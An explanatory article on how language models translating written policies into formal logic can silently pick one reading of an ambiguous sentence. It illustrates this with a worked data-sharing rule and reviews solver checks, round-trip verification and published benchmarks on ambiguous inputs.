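# Silent disambiguation when language models translate written policies into logic

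## How a written policy becomes logic, and where a meaning gets chosen

Companies, public agencies and legislatures write their rules in ordinary prose, which computers check badly. Computers are much better at checking formal logic, because every statement in it has a fixed structure and meaning, but few people who write policies can write logic. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of prose into logical formulas, would spare them from having to, and large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, have made it practical for long documents. A company can now give its refund policy to a model, receive a set of formulas, and have a second program search them for contradictions or test a chatbot's answers against them.

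The policy author is the person or body with the authority to say what a policy means. The translator is the model, program or person that turns the policy's sentences into formulas, and the resulting formula or set of formulas is a formalization. A formula has exactly one meaning, so when a sentence has more than one, the translator has to choose between them. A language model can do this without mentioning that there was a choice. The policy author then has a precise, machine-checked version of a rule that they may never have intended.

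### From policy text to verdict

Engineers at Amazon Web Services built a policy checker called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps using a park's admission policy as an example. The system splits the document into spans of text, and a language model picks out the statements in each span that it can formalize. For each statement, the model declares variables, each with a type and an English description. For example, `isLowSeason` is true or false, and `admissionFeeAfterDiscount` is a number. The model then writes rules over these variables in SMT-LIB, a standard logic language that puts the operator before its arguments. The sentence that sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`. Finally, the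 system merges very similar variables and combines all the rules into one policy model.

Other systems follow the same order, from text to variables, formulas, solver and verdict, but differ in the details. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, fix 85 variables in advance for the 64 safety requirements of a dialysis machine, so that formulas written separately can be combined. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the model writes a logic program whose solutions are the outcomes the policy allows.

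A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together and, if they can, gives an example. The usual kind is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that it has two main parts. One handles the logical structure built from "and", "or" and "not", and the other handles a subject such as arithmetic. Suppose the formulas require that the fee be above 50, and that either the fee be below 40 or the visitor be a member. The first part tries "below 40", but the second finds that no number is both above 50 and below 40. The first part then tries membership, and the solver returns an example in which the fee is 51 and the visitor is a member.

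Anything a user wants to know has to be put as such a question. A consistency check tests whether all the formalized rules can hold at once. If they cannot, the solver can identify a set of rules that conflict. To test whether a claim follows from the rules, one adds the claim's negation and checks whether it and the rules can all be true together. If they cannot, the claim follows. In the park example, a senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. The solver finds one case in which the chatbot is right and another in which the visitor first buys discounted credit and gets in for about $35.34. The answer is therefore consistent with the policy but does not follow from it.

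### The contractor rule

Take a sentence of the kind that any data-protection policy might contain:

> Staff may share a customer record with a contractor only if a manager approves and the record is anonymised or the contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Let *m* stand for the manager's approval, *a* for the anonymised record and *s* for the signed agreement. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", and an arrow means that whenever the left side is true the right side must be true as well. The sentence has two readings, a reading being one of the distinct meanings that a sentence allows, each with its own formula:

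- Reading 1: share → m ∧ (a ∨ s)
- Reading 2: share → (m ∧ a) ∨ s

Under reading 1, a manager must always approve, and one of the two safeguards must also be in place. Under reading 2, a signed agreement is enough by itself. The three conditions give eight combinations.

| Manager approves (m) | Record anonymised (a) | Agreement signed (s) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permits | permits |
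| yes | yes | no | permits | permits |
| yes | no | yes | permits | permits |
| yes | no | no | forbids | forbids |
| no | yes | yes | forbids | permits |
| no | yes | no | forbids | forbids |
| no | no | yes | forbids | permits |
| no | no | no | forbids | forbids |

Reading 1 permits sharing in three combinations and reading 2 in five. They differ only in the two rows where the contractor has signed and no manager has approved. Reading 2 permits sharing in both, including the one where the record still has the customer's name on it.

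Given both formulas, a solver can find such rows automatically. A query for a case that reading 2 allows and reading 1 forbids returns *s* true and *m* false. Such a concrete case is called a witness. A query for the reverse finds no case, because reading 2 allows everything that reading 1 allows.

When only one formula is available, the answer to a question about the policy depends on which reading that formula encodes. For example, if the question is whether staff may ever share a record without a manager's approval, the correct answer is "no" under the formula for reading 1 and "yes, if the contractor has signed" under the formula for reading 2.

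### Where double meanings come from

The contractor rule is ambiguous in how "and" and "or" group. In their handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) discuss a similar rule, under which an aircraft raises an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or could soon enter restricted airspace. Under one grouping, a friendly aircraft that could soon enter restricted airspace raises an alert. *Law Smells* (2021) reports that many sentences of the United States Code also contain several of these connectives. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes how the paired forms "both … and" and "either … or" can remove the ambiguity in English. If the policy author had written "a manager approves and either the record is anonymised or the contractor has signed", only reading 1 would be possible.

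Using "every" and "a" together can create a different kind of ambiguity. "Every department must report breaches to a privacy officer" may require one officer for the whole company or allow each department its own. In logic, the two readings differ in the order of their quantifiers: "there is an officer such that every department…" or "for every department there is an officer…". Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, gives the example of a building rule that all the lights in any room have a single on-off switch. This could mean that each light has its own switch or that the whole room shares one.

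A phrase may also attach to either of two parts of a sentence. In "Staff must answer complaints about orders placed within 30 days", the phrase "within 30 days" sets a deadline for staff if it modifies "answer", but limits which orders are covered if it modifies "placed". Similarly, a pronoun may refer to either of two nouns. In "When a contractor hands a project to an employee, IT must reset their password", "their" may refer to the contractor or the employee.

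Some ambiguities affect only a single value. "Purchases up to £500 need no approval" can become *amount ≤ 500* or *amount < 500*, which differ only for a purchase of exactly £500. A permitted temperature range has this ambiguity at both ends, as Hall and Eiers found with dialysis fluid. An ambiguous exception can determine whether a whole duty applies. "Visitors must sign in and wear a badge, except on open days" may lift both duties on open days or only the duty to wear a badge. If *o* means an open day, *i* signing in and *b* wearing a badge, the first reading is ¬o → (i ∧ b) and the second is i ∧ (¬o → b), where ¬ means "not".

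These sources of ambiguity combine, so a policy with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 possible formalizations. Layman Allen, a lawyer who proposed in the 1950s that drafters borrow from symbolic logic, analyzed a section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may cancel a sale. The section names three conditions: the goods are undelivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives notice. The three together clearly suffice, but it is less clear whether each is necessary or whether the seller could, for example, cancel without notice. Since each condition may or may not be necessary, Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, counted eight readings of one sentence. He had set aside the section's uses of "or", which he thought were also ambiguous because "or" may or may not exclude "both". The contractor rule has a similar problem. "Only if" makes the conditions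 necessary for sharing, but neither the sentence nor the two formulas above settle whether meeting them is sufficient.

### Vague words and wrong translations

Ambiguity differs from vagueness, though everyday speech often confuses the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves "ambiguous" for expressions with several legitimate interpretations, and gives borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness. "Staff must report serious incidents promptly" is vague because "promptly" gradually stops applying as the hours pass, with no short list of meanings to choose from. A translator that turns the word into "within 24 hours" adds a cutoff that the policy didn't contain. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* makes the same distinction, between uncertainty over how a form of words maps onto a structure and uncertainty over what a particular term means. Allen observed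 in another essay that legal drafters more often intend their vagueness, whereas their ambiguities tend to be accidental. A drafter who writes "promptly" usually knows that someone will have to exercise judgment later, while whoever wrote the contractor rule may well think it is clear.

An ambiguous word is not always easy to distinguish from one with a broad meaning. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) considers the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. It supposes that a model returns four formulas of different strength, from "any valid credential" up to an encrypted connection with certificates on both sides plus a signed token. The paper treats the rule as ambiguous until context settles its meaning. A linguist might object that "authenticated" has one broad meaning that covers all four arrangements, much as "cousin" covers both sexes without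 being ambiguous. This objection matters less when writing a formula, because the four candidates still admit different requests. Cases like the contractor rule are clearer, because the competing meanings are distinct and nobody could intend them all at once.

The third case is mistranslation, where the formula matches none of the sentence's readings. A model would mistranslate the contractor rule if it rendered it as share → m ∧ a ∧ s, which demands all three conditions, or if it left out the signed agreement. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) lists errors of this type, including an "and" where the legal text calls for "or" and a permission translated as an obligation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also distinguishes cases where a model overreaches or drops part of a statement from cases where the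 statement has no single formal counterpart. The distinction matters in practice because a careful reviewer who compares a mistranslation with its sentence can see that it is wrong, but may find reading 2 a perfectly fair rendering of the contractor rule.

### Why a formula forces the choice

Written prose usually has no brackets, so readers group the words themselves, often from a sense of what the writer must have wanted. In logical notation, the grouping has to be fixed. In SMT-LIB, the condition in the contractor rule is either `(and m (or a s))` (reading 1) or `(or (and m a) s)` (reading 2), and there is no way to write "whichever of these the author meant". Notations that allow brackets to be left out rely on a convention to determine the grouping. Under the common convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so m ∧ a ∨ s is reading 2, but Berry and colleagues warn that nobody can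 assume that convention for English. Joining the two readings with "or" doesn't keep the translation neutral either. Reading 2 permits everything that reading 1 permits, so "reading 1 or reading 2" is logically the same rule as reading 2.

A policy written in prose can leave the choice between meanings open, which a formula cannot do. Berry and colleagues cite the computer scientist Goguen, who considered this an advantage of natural language because requirements can develop without every conflict being settled too early, and parties who disagree can sign a deliberately ambiguous text. Allen's notation let a drafter keep an ordinary lower-case "or" or "if" to mark an ambiguity as intended, but the languages used by solvers have no such mark.

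Allen saw the forced choice as a benefit. A drafter who put the sales section into his notation would run into the question about notice and have to answer it or deliberately leave it open. This benefit depends on the translator being able to answer, as Allen's drafter could. The builders of a system for reasoning about school admissions, described in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024), had not written the rules and needed an expert to specify a single interpretation. When a language model translates a policy, the same question arises while it is generating a formula, without the policy's author there to answer. Bayless and colleagues say that policies often contain ambiguities that only subject-matter experts can resolve, and they provide tools for these experts to inspect and correct the rules, but this step is optional.

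Silent disambiguation occurs when a sentence allows several readings and the translator adopts one without reporting that there were others. A translator that returns both formulas for the contractor rule has not disambiguated it. One that returns reading 1 with a note about the other grouping has disambiguated it openly, and the policy author can overrule the choice. Silence counts even when the translator picks the intended reading, because the author still does not learn that the sentence was ambiguous. No later check of the formula makes up for the missing note, because only the user knows the intended reading of an ambiguous text, as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*.

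The definition does not depend on whether the translator noticed another reading. This differs from unconscious disambiguation, an older idea in software engineering, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Berry located the danger at the point where someone moves from prose to a formal language. Hall and Eiers extend the concern to language models, which "may silently commit to one" reading. It is hard to establish whether a model in any sense registered an alternative, but we can check its output to see whether it reported one.

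People silently resolved ambiguities in written requirements long before language models did. Berry and colleagues retell the case of a requirement to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level varied continuously, so "stays above" could refer to the mean over those seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers "quietly assumed" the minimum. Under that reading, the pumps can keep running while the water gets dangerously high, because large, fast waves keep taking the level below the mark. Berry and colleagues were writing a handbook on ambiguity, and they admit that they had seen only that reading themselves.

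## What a solver's verdict can and cannot show about the author's meaning

The engineers who took "stays above 100 metres" to mean the minimum level could have used a solver to prove their program correct. The proof would have been valid, but the water could still have risen dangerously high, because the formula leaves out the other possible meanings of "stays above".

A solver's verdict depends only on the formulas it receives. Suppose two companies adopt the contractor rule word for word, one meaning reading 1 and the other reading 2, and both use a translator that returns the formula for reading 2. The solver gets the same input from both companies, so it returns the same verdict. Whenever the two readings give different answers, the company that means reading 1 gets the wrong one. More queries or a better solver would not help, because the formula would be the same.

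Program verification has the same limitation. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier checks a program against its specification, not against the requirement behind it. If the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification says only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. One part of their benchmark uses Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. The verifier accepts all 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in that part, as the design of that part requires. A reader could see the mismatch by comparing the requirement with the specification, but the same comparison would show no mismatch for the contractor rule, since reading 2 fits the sentence.

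Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance from fidelity. Solvers can decide conformance, which is whether something, such as a program, satisfies one formal reading of a requirement, but no procedure decides fidelity, which is whether that reading means what the prose means. False assurance arises when someone takes a correct verdict about the formulas as a verdict about the policy the author meant. (Shashank's narrower definition covers only cases where the certified property fails under the author's reading.) In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong translation passes false assurance to every verifier that relies on it. For example, a company that tests its chatbot against the formula for reading 2 will approve every answer that calls a signed agreement sufficient.

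### Four standard checks

An auditor can ask about more than contradictions. Hall and Eiers define four checks for a set of requirements. Let *C* stand for background facts, such as that no flow rate is negative, and write each rule as p → q, where *p* is the trigger and *q* is what must then hold. To try the checks on the contractor rule, add a second rule to the policy:

> A contractor who has signed must be given any record they request.

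If *r* means that the contractor has requested the record, this rule is s ∧ r → share. The table gives the results for the contractor rule in this two-rule policy. A "no" on any check would signal a problem.

| Check | Question for the solver | What "no" would mean | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can *C* and all the rules hold together? | The rules contradict each other | yes | yes |
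| Vacuity | Can *C* and *p* hold together? | The rule never applies | yes | yes |
| Violatability | Can *C*, *p* and ¬q hold together? | Nobody could ever break the rule | yes | yes |
| Redundancy | Can *C*, the other rules, *p* and ¬q hold together? | The other rules already enforce this one | yes | yes |

Both readings give the same results. A single case is enough for the last three checks: someone shares a record that nobody has anonymised, without a manager's approval, with a contractor who has neither signed nor asked for it.

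These checks catch a wrong reading only if it creates a structural flaw in the policy. The consistency check would expose a reading that conflicts with the other rules in every possible case. The vacuity check, which Amster and colleagues trace to an old worry that a property may hold for reasons unrelated to its purpose, would expose a reading whose trigger can never occur. The violatability check would expose a reading that requires only what the background facts already guarantee.

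One requirement for the dialysis machine says what must happen when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid goes beyond permissible limits. Another says that conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". The formalization treated this range as something that always holds, so conductivity could never go beyond the limits, and the solver's redundancy check flagged the safety response as redundant. Hall and Eiers regard such a flag as a reason for an engineer to look again. The range may have been a target that the machine can miss, and the formula may have turned "must" into "always does".

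The contractor rule gives no such hint. If the author meant reading 1 but the translator adopted reading 2, even the solver's example violations will not reveal the mismatch. Reading 2 forbids three combinations of the conditions, and reading 1 also forbids all three, so every violation the solver can show will look right to the author.

All four checks test only how the formulas relate to one another. *SWE-Proof* (2026) likewise argues that whether a specification models the right things is a separate question from whether it is internally consistent. It makes this argument when rejecting a specification that omitted the text a program should return after two different errors.

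### A conflict that only one reading contains

The ordinary consistency check is easy to pass because the solver needs only one case in which all the rules hold. Here, a case where nobody requests or shares anything is enough. A stricter check tests whether any situation leaves staff with no permitted action. Shashank calls such a situation a conflict, meaning an input for which every possible output breaks at least one rule.

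In the two-rule policy, staff can either share a record or withhold it. Withholding breaks the second rule exactly when the contractor has signed and has requested the record, that is, when s ∧ r. Sharing breaks the contractor rule exactly when its condition fails. A conflict therefore needs both at once:

- Reading 1: s ∧ r ∧ ¬(m ∧ (a ∨ s))
- Reading 2: s ∧ r ∧ ¬((m ∧ a) ∨ s)

Under reading 2, the policy has no conflict, because the first part requires *s* to be true and the last part requires it to be false. Under reading 1, *s* is true, which makes "a ∨ s" true, so the last part reduces to ¬m. The solver returns a case in which the contractor has signed and requested the record, and no manager has approved. Staff must then both hand over the record and withhold it, whether or not anyone has anonymised it.

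If the author meant reading 1 and the translator used reading 2, the audit reports no conflict. The report is correct about the formulas, but the author learns of the problem when a signed contractor asks for a record while the manager is away.

In Shashank's experiments, a gift-card program had to keep the balance at or below $500, add a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and reject a load "that would take it over" the cap. The wording leaves open whether the bonus counts as part of the load. If the bonus does not count, the program must accept a $495.01 load on an empty card, and the bonus then pushes the balance over the cap. If it does count, the program can reject the load and avoid the conflict. Two language models formalized the rules separately, and both counted the bonus, so the search for conflicts under their formulas found none. Shashank then proved that three model-written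 programs satisfied these formulas for every input. The proofs made it more certain that the programs conformed to the formulas, but did not establish whether the rules' author meant the bonus to count.

The reverse error occurs when the solver reports a contradiction that the author's intended policy does not contain. If the author meant reading 2 but the translator adopted reading 1, the author will be told that the two rules conflict. They may then "repair" the second rule by requiring a manager's approval, which would deny signed contractors records they were supposed to get. Shashank also tested instructions for a product-launch email, which asked for a greeting, three sentences about features, a benefit sentence after each, and a body of under seven sentences. A solver proved in 12 seconds that no email can comply if the greeting counts toward the body, because the body then has at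 least seven sentences. If the author did not mean to count the greeting, the body can have six sentences and the instructions can be followed.

A wrongly reported conflict is easier to notice than a missed one, because only a reported conflict comes with a case the author can check. An author who meant reading 2 may look at the signed contractor without a manager's approval and object that the rule allows this.

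### Why a round-trip check can pass

A round-trip check looks for translation errors without a correct formula for comparison. A model translates the formula back into prose, another call formalizes that prose, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one step changed the meaning.

Suppose the translator has adopted reading 2 of the contractor rule. A clear back-translation would be: "Staff may share a customer record with a contractor only if at least one of the following is true: the contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement, or a manager has approved and the record is anonymised." The conditions in this sentence can be grouped in only one way, so a competent translator will turn it into reading 2 again, and the check will pass. The check would also have passed if the translator had adopted reading 1, because a clear back-translation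 of that formula would have led back to reading 1.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, built a check of this kind for Texas traffic and wildlife law. They warn that the process may settle on a formula that comes back unchanged each time (a fixed point) but does not represent the original text, so they call agreement "necessary but not sufficient". An ambiguous sentence has a fixed point for each of its readings. The translator picks one reading in the first step, and the solver never compares the resulting formula with the original sentence.

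Better back-translation therefore makes the check less sensitive to ambiguity. The check can detect the choice of reading only if the back-translation repeats the ambiguous wording and the next translator reads it the other way. Amrollahi and colleagues found this among the rules their system could not repair, in compound conditions where the two formulas arranged "and" and "or" differently. But the system tries to repair every disagreement by revising one of the steps until the formulas match. If ambiguity caused the disagreement, a successful repair removes the only sign of that ambiguity.

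Other systems compare the back-translation with the original prose, so the author's sentence is at least part of the test. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) score how similar the wording is, but they say that the score measures the stability of the loop and does not test whether text and formula are equivalent. Amster and colleagues have a second model judge whether the two texts express the same guarantee and answer "confirmed" or "disputed". For the contractor rule, the model could defensibly answer "confirmed" for either formula. A careful judge might notice that the sentence is ambiguous, but could not tell from it which reading the author meant.

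### One audit among 1,024 policies

A text with *k* independent two-way ambiguities could express 2^k policies, and an audit of one formalization covers only one of them. With ten ambiguities, that leaves 1,023 unexamined. A translator that independently picks the intended reading of each ambiguity nine times out of ten will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The count is an upper limit on the uncertainty, because ambiguities in one document are often linked. *On Reasoning with Ambiguities* gives the sentence "If the students get £10 then they buy books". Someone who also learns that the students get £10 should be able to conclude that they buy books, but only if "get £10" means the same thing both times, either £10 each or £10 between them. The paper concludes that ambiguous sentences of the same type have to be resolved together. If one drafter used the "and … or" pattern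 of the contractor rule in ten places and always meant the same grouping, there are two possible policies, not 1,024. There is less reason to expect this consistency in a policy that several departments have amended over the years.

Many of the combinations also give the same answer to any particular question. For example, whether visitors must wear badges on open days doesn't affect who may receive customer records.

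### Requiring a property to hold under every reading

A stronger standard counts a property as assured only if it holds under every reading the author could reasonably have intended. *A Tableaux Calculus for Ambiguous Quantification* uses a similar rule, under which an ambiguous statement is valid only if all its disambiguations are. An inference from one ambiguous sentence to another must hold for every combination of their readings. Taken literally, this means the contractor rule does not follow from itself, because reading 2 permits cases that reading 1 forbids. *On Reasoning with Ambiguities* proposes giving every occurrence of a repeated sentence the same reading, which avoids this result.

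For the contractor rule, the standard separates the claims the text settles from those it leaves open. "Every shared record is anonymised or goes to a contractor who has signed" holds under both readings, so the author can rely on it whichever they meant. "Nobody shares a record without a manager's approval" fails under reading 2, and "The two rules never conflict" fails under reading 1.

Checking every reading separately would soon take a lot of computation, but it is often unnecessary. Reading 1 is stricter than reading 2, so it rules out everything that reading 2 rules out. A question about what the policy rules out therefore needs only the most permissive reading. A check for conflicts needs only the strictest reading, because if that one always leaves staff a permitted action, the looser one does too. If ten two-way ambiguities are all ordered in this way, one query on the most permissive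 or the strictest reading, depending on the question, replaces 1,024.

Most of the ambiguities described earlier have readings that can be ordered by strictness. Requiring one privacy officer for the whole company is stricter than requiring one for each department, and a duty to sign in every day is stricter than one that does not apply on open days. The readings of the password rule have no such order, because resetting the contractor's password does not reset the employee's. There may also be no order when several rules share an ambiguous definition. If staff may share records only in an "approved transfer" and must log every approved transfer, a wider definition loosens the first rule and tightens the second.

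For readings without an order, a solver can still check in a single query whether a claim must always hold. The query joins the readings of each sentence with "or", because a claim follows from "A or B" exactly when it follows from A and from B separately. This is only a device for the query. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* explains that an ambiguous sentence does not mean the disjunction of its readings, since that would give it a single sense. The device also does not work for finding conflicts, because "reading 1 or reading 2" is equivalent to reading 2, and the query would miss the conflict in reading 1.

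Some ambiguities are harmless given the rest of the policy. If another rule bars records from leaving the company without a manager's approval, readings 1 and 2 permit exactly the same cases. A more serious limitation is that someone must first list the admissible readings. In the gift-card test, Shashank's system required two independent formalizations to agree before it certified anything, and both used the same reading. The system had marked the wording as ambiguous in the rule about the cap, but it still certified another rule that depended on the same question.

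### Whether human translators have the same problem

The same limits apply when a person writes the formula by hand, because the solver still has no information about what that person meant. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, states the general principle that verification presupposes a specification, since nobody can check that a system is correct without first saying what "correct" would mean. One could therefore fairly object that the argument so far counts against every use of formal methods, including those that engineers have relied on for decades.

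One reply is that a human translator at least knows there was a choice, and can record it or ask about it. Some evidence supports this. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that verification engineers and domain experts typically resolve misunderstandings through repeated discussion. Kekatos and colleagues note that a published fact-check by a human shows which interpretation of the claim it relies on, while an automated checker usually shows little beyond a label.

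The reply is false as a general claim about people, though. The engineers in the pump case did not discuss "stays above", and the handbook's authors had missed the other readings. *Ambiguity detection and mental models of discourse* (Khemlani, 2024) describes a study by Laursen and colleagues at Bournemouth University of how people read naturalistic texts. Participants often failed to detect an ambiguity when the description fitted a possibility they already had in mind. A translator who has settled on one reading can miss the others in much the same way.

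It matters more whether the translator is also the policy author. An author who formalizes their own rule and sees only one reading will usually see the one they meant, so the formula comes out right even though they never noticed the alternative. An engineer or a language model formalizing someone else's rule lacks this protection. The model is at a disadvantage to the engineer because of how the work is arranged. An engineer who spends weeks on a specification with the domain experts has many chances to ask what a sentence means, or to be corrected by someone who knows. Hall and Eiers's system translates all 64 dialysis requirements in one batch, so any such chance has to be built in.

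## Experiments with sentences known to have two meanings

Researchers can test whether a model offers more than one reading without help by giving it sentences for which they have already written a formula for each reading. *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) builds such a test from templates, covering five types of ambiguity with two formulas for each sentence.

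| Type | Sentence | One reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | The man saw the boy with the telescope | The boy had the telescope | The man used the telescope |
| "Every … a" | Every cow saw a dog | All the cows saw the same dog | Each cow saw a dog, perhaps a different one |
| "A … every" | A cow saw every dog | One cow saw all the dogs | For each dog, some cow saw it |
| Pronoun | Mary saw the woman and she smiled | Mary smiled | The woman smiled |
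| "And … or" | The man drank and ate or swam | He drank and ate, or he swam | He drank, and he either ate or swam |

The last sentence has the same structure as the contractor rule.

### Looking for both formulas

The models had to assemble each formula from parts. For the telescope sentences, the prompt showed how to translate "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope". These examples were enough to build the formula for either meaning, but the prompt contained no ambiguous sentence of the type being tested. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each translated 200 sentences per type.

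For each sentence, the researchers checked whether a model's five top-ranked formulas included both readings. The model's score is the percentage of sentences for which they did. This is a generous test, because even with a model that scored 100, users would not see the second reading if the translator returned only the top-ranked formula.

Of the 35 combinations of model and ambiguity type, 28 scored 0. The largest version of Codegen, a model trained on code and text, had the highest score, 15% on the "and … or" sentences. The five formulas tended to be variations on a single reading.

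Some of the zeros are unrelated to ambiguity. Llama-13B, for example, never produced a correct formula for either reading. GPT-3.5's zeros are more informative, because it gave one reading of the telescope and "every … a" sentences almost perfectly but never gave the other alongside it. On the pronoun and "and … or" sentences, it chose one reading for some sentences and the other for others, even though they came from the same template. If a translator did this to a policy with ten rules structured like the contractor rule, it could group the terms one way in some rules and another way in others.

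The probabilities did show some sign of the second reading. For both quantifier types and the "and … or" type, the largest Codegen model was less confident at the points where the two formulas diverge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also note that they used a standard search for the most probable outputs, and that one favouring variety might have found both readings more often. But a policy author who receives only the finished formula doesn't see the lower confidence or the second-ranked formula.

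The study's own paraphrases show how easily a translation between logic and English can go wrong. The paper explains the first reading of "Every cow saw a dog" as meaning that there is exactly one dog. But the formula only requires at least one dog that every cow saw, and it would need a further condition to rule out other dogs. Similarly, a formula requiring an officer to whom every department reports still allows the company to appoint other officers.

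### Prompts that show both readings

In a second experiment, each prompt contained ten translated sentences of the ambiguous type. The researchers varied how many of the ten used the first reading, from none to all, and tested 100 sentences at each setting. Most models followed the examples. On the "every … a" sentences, one of the smaller Codegen models produced the first reading at almost exactly the rate it appeared in the prompt. The match was looser for the telescope sentences. The examples also overrode the strong preferences for one reading of the quantifier sentences that models had shown without examples.

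Stengel-Eskin and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that models can represent both readings once their input contains both. It is less reassuring for a policy author, because the models matched the proportions across many sentences but still produced a single formula for each output. If six of the ten examples used reading 1 of the contractor rule, a model that matched this proportion perfectly would translate about 60 of 100 similar rules with reading 1 and 40 with reading 2, a mixture nobody would want. If a company used its earlier formalizations as examples, and they all happened to use reading 2, the model would probably continue to use it.

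### Ambiguous questions to databases

A database query, like a formula, has only one meaning. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) found that models typically produce only their preferred interpretations of ambiguous requests. For example, if a database holds both star ratings and guest reviews, a user who writes "return the rating of each hotel" may want the stars, the reviews or both.

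They tested this on two collections of questions that remain ambiguous even when the model can see the database. AmbiQT has about 1,800 usable test questions, most of them ambiguous because two columns or tables have similar names. Ambrosia has about 1,000 ambiguous questions written by people, including attachment and quantifier ambiguities like those above. The researchers first told Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write several queries whenever a question was ambiguous. Even with this instruction, it found every valid query for only 12.3% of the AmbiQT questions and 0.9% of the Ambrosia questions.

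The researchers' own method separates finding the meanings from writing the queries. One model lists the possible meanings in plain English. A second, trained model then reads the question and the list, and either adds any missing meanings or marks the list as complete. Finally, a larger model that specialises in code turns each meaning into a query. To train the second model, the researchers ran the queries for the listed meanings on the database. If none returned the same result as a reference query, they knew the list lacked that query's meaning.

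| Method | AmbiQT: at least one valid query | AmbiQT: all valid queries | Ambrosia: at least one valid query | Ambrosia: all valid queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for several queries directly | 62.3% | 12.3% | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| Train a model to write several queries | 82.1% | 63.2% | 38.0% | 0.4% |
| List meanings, then write queries | 81.8% | 26.0% | 81.9% | 16.9% |
| List meanings, have the model correct its list, then write queries | 77.4% | 13.9% | 65.7% | 5.9% |
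| List meanings, add missing ones, then write queries | 92.3% | 53.2% | 84.4% | 18.8% |

Adding the missing meanings doubled full coverage on AmbiQT but raised it by only about two points on Ambrosia. The second model had trained on AmbiQT's kind of ambiguity, and most of what it learned did not transfer to Ambrosia. The problem was more severe for the model trained to write several queries directly, which scored 63.2% on one collection and 0.4% on the other. Asking the model to correct its own list made the results worse because it deleted valid meanings.

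Part of the improvement over direct prompting has little to do with ambiguity, since the methods that list meanings also use a larger model to write the queries. On Ambrosia's unambiguous questions, listing meanings and then writing queries raised the success rate from 35.9% to 75.1%. Query writing still limits performance. Even when Saparina and Lapata supplied the correct meanings, the larger model produced the full set of queries for only 49.0% of the ambiguous questions.

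### Newer models and single reference answers

Newer models translate single sentences into logic much better than the models of 2023. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and a fixed vocabulary, then used a solver to check whether the resulting formula was equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 94% of a set of textbook exercises. Without a fixed vocabulary, two correct translations may be impossible to compare. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* explains that "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula about students and exams, or one that treats "passed some exam" as a single property and does not represent exams as objects.

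Each sentence has only one reference formula, so this kind of score does not measure how a model handles ambiguity. A model gets no credit for adopting another legitimate reading, and it gets full credit for adopting the reference reading even if it does not mention the alternative.

The same problem affects an April 2026 evaluation of translation into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the previous step". In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over all models and prompts, only 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, although the best combination reached 72%. They then gave Claude 4.5 a sample of 56 security requirements on matters such as when a user must log in again. With the variables supplied, 38% to 59% of its formulas matched, depending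 on the prompt.

Danso and colleagues attribute most failures to temporal operators in the wrong place or with the wrong scope. Many of these are surely mistranslations, but the scoring cannot distinguish them from translations of another reading of the sentence. One test sentence begins "It previously held that if x1 was true…". Here "previously" could mean at the step just before or at some earlier time, and the reference formula can encode only one of these.

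In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check three collections of sentences translated into logic. They counted an entry as ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, it had several defensible formulas that were not equivalent. They found ambiguity in 49 of 275 entries in FOLIO (written by people), 51 of 100 sampled from MALLS (generated by GPT-4) and 18 of 213 textbook exercises. The reviewers initially disagreed about whether an entry was ambiguous for 10% of the FOLIO entries and 13% of the MALLS entries, so these counts depend partly on judgment.

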